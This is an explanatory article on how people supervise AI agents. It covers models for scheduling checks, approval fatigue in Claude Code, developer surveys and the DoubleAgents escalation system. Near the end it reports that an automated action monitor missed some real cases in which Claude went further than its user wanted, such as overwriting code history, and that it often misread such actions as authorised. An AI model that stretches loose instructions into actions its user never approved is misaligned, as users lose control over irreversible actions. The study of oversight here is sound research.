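At 50% accuracy per step, checking each step becomes quicker. It takes 8 minutes, while checking once takes 8.5, because the agent often builds its second step on a faulty first one. The two schedules tie at about 62% accuracy. These figures are for a user who keeps to the same schedule after an error. In Zhou and colleagues' formula, the user can switch to the quicker one, which lowers 2.67 to 2.59 and 8.5 to 8.25 without changing which schedule is quicker.

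Errors have more chances to build up in a longer task. For a 16-step image-editing job, the model places a check after nearly every step if the agent is at most 70% accurate per step. At 99% accuracy per step, it leaves only the check at the end, even though the agent would still make a mistake in about 15% of these jobs.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then asked 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants saw a "working" screen followed by prepared screenshots, with mistakes copied from real agents. They did each kind of task twice, once with a single check at the end and once with checks at points set by the model.

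The model's checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%). The benefit depended on where the mistake was. The extra checks cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early, because an early mistake spoils everything after it. They cut it by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle. When it came late, they added 4.5%, since the earlier checks had found nothing and there was little to redo. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred a single check at the end.

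The saving would probably be smaller with a better agent. The researchers assumed accuracies of 87.5% to 93% per step, at which the agent would complete about a third of the tasks without a mistake. They also put a mistake in six of each participant's seven trials. The reported statistics cover three pairs of trials per person, which implies that the average leaves out the trial without a mistake, where extra checks could only add time.

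The agent was running for 78% of the measured time. Someone waiting for an agent at home can read a book or answer the phone. A single check at the end lets them do so undisturbed, whereas intermediate checks interrupt them several times, and the model doesn't include these interruptions. Most participants (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow, but they had nothing else to do during a 15-minute session.

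The exact position of the checks may not matter much. In computer simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best schedule with randomly placed checks. A product could probably get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks.

### Mistakes that the agent can't redo

The model assumes that a check always reveals a mistake if there is one. But people often miss planted bugs and wrong answers. Even in Zhou and colleagues' study of eight people, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. After a check, the model treats all the earlier work as correct, so a user who overlooks a wrong date at step four would start looking for the problem at step five.

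The task also needs a clear difference between right and wrong. In one of the trials, the agent chose a hotel that was slightly more expensive but closer to public transport, and it was hard to say whether that was a mistake. An email's tone is at least as hard to judge.

Email raises a more basic difficulty because the model accounts only for time. The agent can replace a wrong item in a shopping cart, but it can't take back a message that the professor has already read. For a very accurate agent, the model recommends one check after the last step, which is too late if that step is sending the email. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing an email sent to the wrong recipient, and suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

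The rule for a single check helps decide which emails are worth checking. If 1% of an agent's emails contain a serious mistake, the user catches 40% of those mistakes, and reading a draft takes a minute, then a check is worthwhile when a mistake would do more than 250 minutes' worth of damage. A message that offends a client could easily do that much, but a clumsy reminder about a meeting won't.

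### What happens when an agent asks too often

Until August 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, normally asked users to approve individual commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* earlier put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

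A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose one request in a hundred is dangerous. A reviewer who judged every request perfectly would approve 99% of them, and one who never looked would approve 100%. Someone who rejected three in a hundred at random would match the 97% approval rate of Claude Code's users but catch only 3% of the dangerous requests. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they do push back on some things. But plans may need changing more often than single commands, and rejecting a plan may only mean the user prefers another approach.

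Review times can also suggest that people are paying less attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes checking whether people spend less and less time on each review while approving at the same rate, or no more time on complicated actions than on simple ones. But people also get quicker with practice, so the best evidence is whether reviewers reject requests already known to be bad.

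Anthropic collected such evidence from 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, rejecting 13.6% of the dangerous ones would lower their share of approved commands only from 1% to 0.87%. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a separate AI model to review actions blocked 89% of the same commands.

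Anthropic had an interest in these results, which favour a feature it was about to make the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not damage anything of their own. They may therefore have been less careful than usual, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Even if ordinary users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, most would still get through.

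Frequent requests for permission also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

### From approving to interrupting

Users who approve less don't necessarily stop supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed logs from Claude Code and found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns to around 9%. (A turn is the period from when Claude starts working to when it stops.)

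Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the logs don't show how closely people were watching, and an agent that runs freely probably also does more in each turn, which leaves more to interrupt. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and in another 17% of cases because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting is a better safeguard for code than for email, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, while an email sends in a second and leaves little time to step in.

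*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said this, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

Approval without close review was most common for using the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%), the category closest to sending email, and least common for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%). Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people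 had used agents. People who take more risks may also see more incidents. The survey relies on developers' own accounts, so it can't show which of them approved anything harmful.

### The effort of supervising

Half of the developers said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding. Both can be true because an agent can save its user an hour of typing but still require twenty minutes of unpleasant concentration.

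Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that burden in an experiment with 60 people who did three programming tasks. According to CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts*, a review of their paper, they compared working without AI to three ways of using the same AI model. Assistance made people faster and more accurate and reduced their immediate workload. But stress and fatigue rose over the tasks, and an index of "verification load" accounted for part of the rise. The index combined signs such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses and switching between windows.

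The link is suggestive, but failed runs and long pauses may also be signs of a hard task, which would be tiring anyway. The experiment also concerned coding assistants, and nobody had to approve an email. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI increased people's workload when they were trying to understand existing code. It attributes this to the extra task of comparing what the AI told them with their own understanding while they were still forming it. Writing code and understanding it may simply differ in how much work the AI takes away. In both cases, though, checking takes effort that a count of clicks doesn't measure.

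### Choosing what to ask about

Designers can reduce how often people are asked to check an agent's work by showing a preview only before certain actions, letting users set rules for each type of action, or having the agent raise only unusual cases. Most products could combine all three.

A preview shows the user what will happen, such as the exact text and recipient of an email. The students who used OpenClaw wanted this. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. These developers may just be more careful, but a list of changes also gives a careful person something to check, unlike a prompt such as "Allow access to Gmail?" A preview still relies on the user to spot problems, and people often miss private details in a draft they like.

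Users can set rules before a task starts for which types of action need approval. A user might let the agent read and draft messages freely, require it to ask before sending, and forbid it to delete anything. Pochampally and colleagues recommend rules of this kind because students' wishes differed so much between jobs. Such rules could spare people many questions. In Anthropic's logs of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. An agent that asked only about those would ask once in 125 actions. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, however, and an agent that mainly handles correspondence would have to ask much more often.

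*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that people still have checking to do when an agent stops asking, since someone must first decide how far its authority extends. The overly broad rules in Claude Code suggest that many people make this decision in a hurry. A rule also has to stay in force throughout the session. Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw did not, but a permission setting that the software enforces separately from the conversation would have.

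Wu and colleagues' results suggest that one set of defaults won't suit everyone, because a cautious person and a relaxed one will want different rules for the same job. Developers rated how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, and differences between activities only 2.1%. All the activities were part of software development, so the small differences between them don't contradict the students' strong reaction to the email.

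Sorting actions by type is also crude, because a thank-you note and a letter of resignation are both emails. With escalation, the agent instead judges each case and asks when something is unclear or outside its instructions. This fits the reasons developers gave for stepping in. The most common was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), well ahead of a risky or destructive command (34%). In addition, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. A request to approve a command doesn't give the user much chance to notice a misunderstanding.

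Escalation fails if an agent does not recognise that a case is unusual. In Anthropic's logs, Claude stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is encouraging. But some of the questions may have been unnecessary, and other agents have been poor judges of whether their own work was correct.

People can block more dangerous commands when an agent asks less often, if fewer requests keep them attentive. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after many requests. If fewer requests kept them at 17%, the agent would need to ask about only about 30% of the dangerous commands for testers to block as many as they would at 5% when asked about all of them. This calculation is rough because nobody has shown that spacing out requests would preserve people's attention. The group-chat experiment on privacy is consistent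 with it, since selective requests worked better than constant ones.

For email, it seems most reasonable to require the agent to always show the user new or delicate messages before sending them, and to ask about anything unexpected. Routine messages could go out under a rule the user has already tested.

### DoubleAgents, a system that learns when to ask

DoubleAgents, built by Long and colleagues, is a system for organising seminars. In their example, Lee, a doctoral student, has to fit four speakers into four dates. He gives the system some of his old emails as models of his style, and he can read and change its policies, which are written in plain English. Under one policy, the system stops contacting a speaker after three unanswered messages.

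The agent first proposes asking all four speakers when they are free, and highlights the policy behind this plan. Lee approves the plan and then the four emails it involves. In the first draft, he corrects the date format and adds that his adviser recommended the speaker. The agent uses the new date format in the next draft without being told again.

Then one speaker asks to give her talk over Zoom. No policy covers this, so the agent stops and asks Lee, who says Zoom is allowed. DoubleAgents stores his answer as a new policy, along with what Long and colleagues call a stop hook, a saved condition for pausing. The agent can then handle the same request from another speaker without asking, but this turns one decision into a general rule. Lee might accept a video talk from a famous professor and still want his own students to come in person.

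Lee can rehearse all of this with simulated speakers before the agent contacts any real ones. Each day takes only a minute or two in rehearsal, so awkward requests come up before they can embarrass him.

The ten people who used the simulated version on two consecutive days reported relying on it more over time, with their average rating rising from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7. The effort they reported fell from 3.20 to 1.88, although this change narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. They were still much less comfortable letting the agent send emails than letting it draft them.

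Participants particularly valued the agent's questions. One called them "one of the most important features of the system" and said they now skimmed the rest, because the agent would flag anything it didn't know. Another had skimmed a speaker's reply and thought the matter was settled until a flag showed that it wasn't. But a user who skims is less likely to find a problem that the agent fails to flag.

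Long and colleagues tested the flagging on 100 prepared scenarios. The AI model classified 93% correctly when it had examples and the current policies, and 88% with only the examples. These figures combine missed problems with needless questions, which have different consequences. The system was worse at finding the policies that applied to a situation, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 1 means it found every relevant policy and no irrelevant ones.

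Two organisers also used DoubleAgents for three real events lasting between 4 and 12 days, inviting 6 to 11 speakers each time. They approved every action, so these trials show the system can be useful under full supervision, but not when it would be safe to relax that supervision. Each organiser had spent at least two hours on rehearsals beforehand. For ten invitations, that may be no quicker than writing the emails by hand, and it makes more sense for someone who can reuse the policies next term. Nobody planted mistakes in the drafts in the laboratory or the real events, so the lower effort could mean that the drafts had improved or that people were reading them less carefully.

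### What products require

Some products are moving away from asking about each action. Claude Code's automated check became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way to do the job. Claude Code returns the decision to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users can still choose manual approval, and Anthropic recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

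Other products have different rules about when an agent needs approval. OpenAI's Dots need approval for purchases, whereas OpenClaw, as the students used it, could send an email without approval.

Anthropic's check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. An email to a client is irreversible and leaves the user's environment, so in principle the check should examine it closely. But Anthropic's published tests come from programming, and they don't show how well the check detects a message that is tactless or reveals too much to the client.

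The errors in those tests suggest that a check on email could wrongly treat a loose request as permission. In an earlier evaluation, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had identified the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user. A request to tidy up some code, for example, did not authorise overwriting its history. Instructions about email are often just as loose. Someone who tells an agent to "sort things out with the landlord" has asked it to write, but may not have agreed to any of the message's contents.
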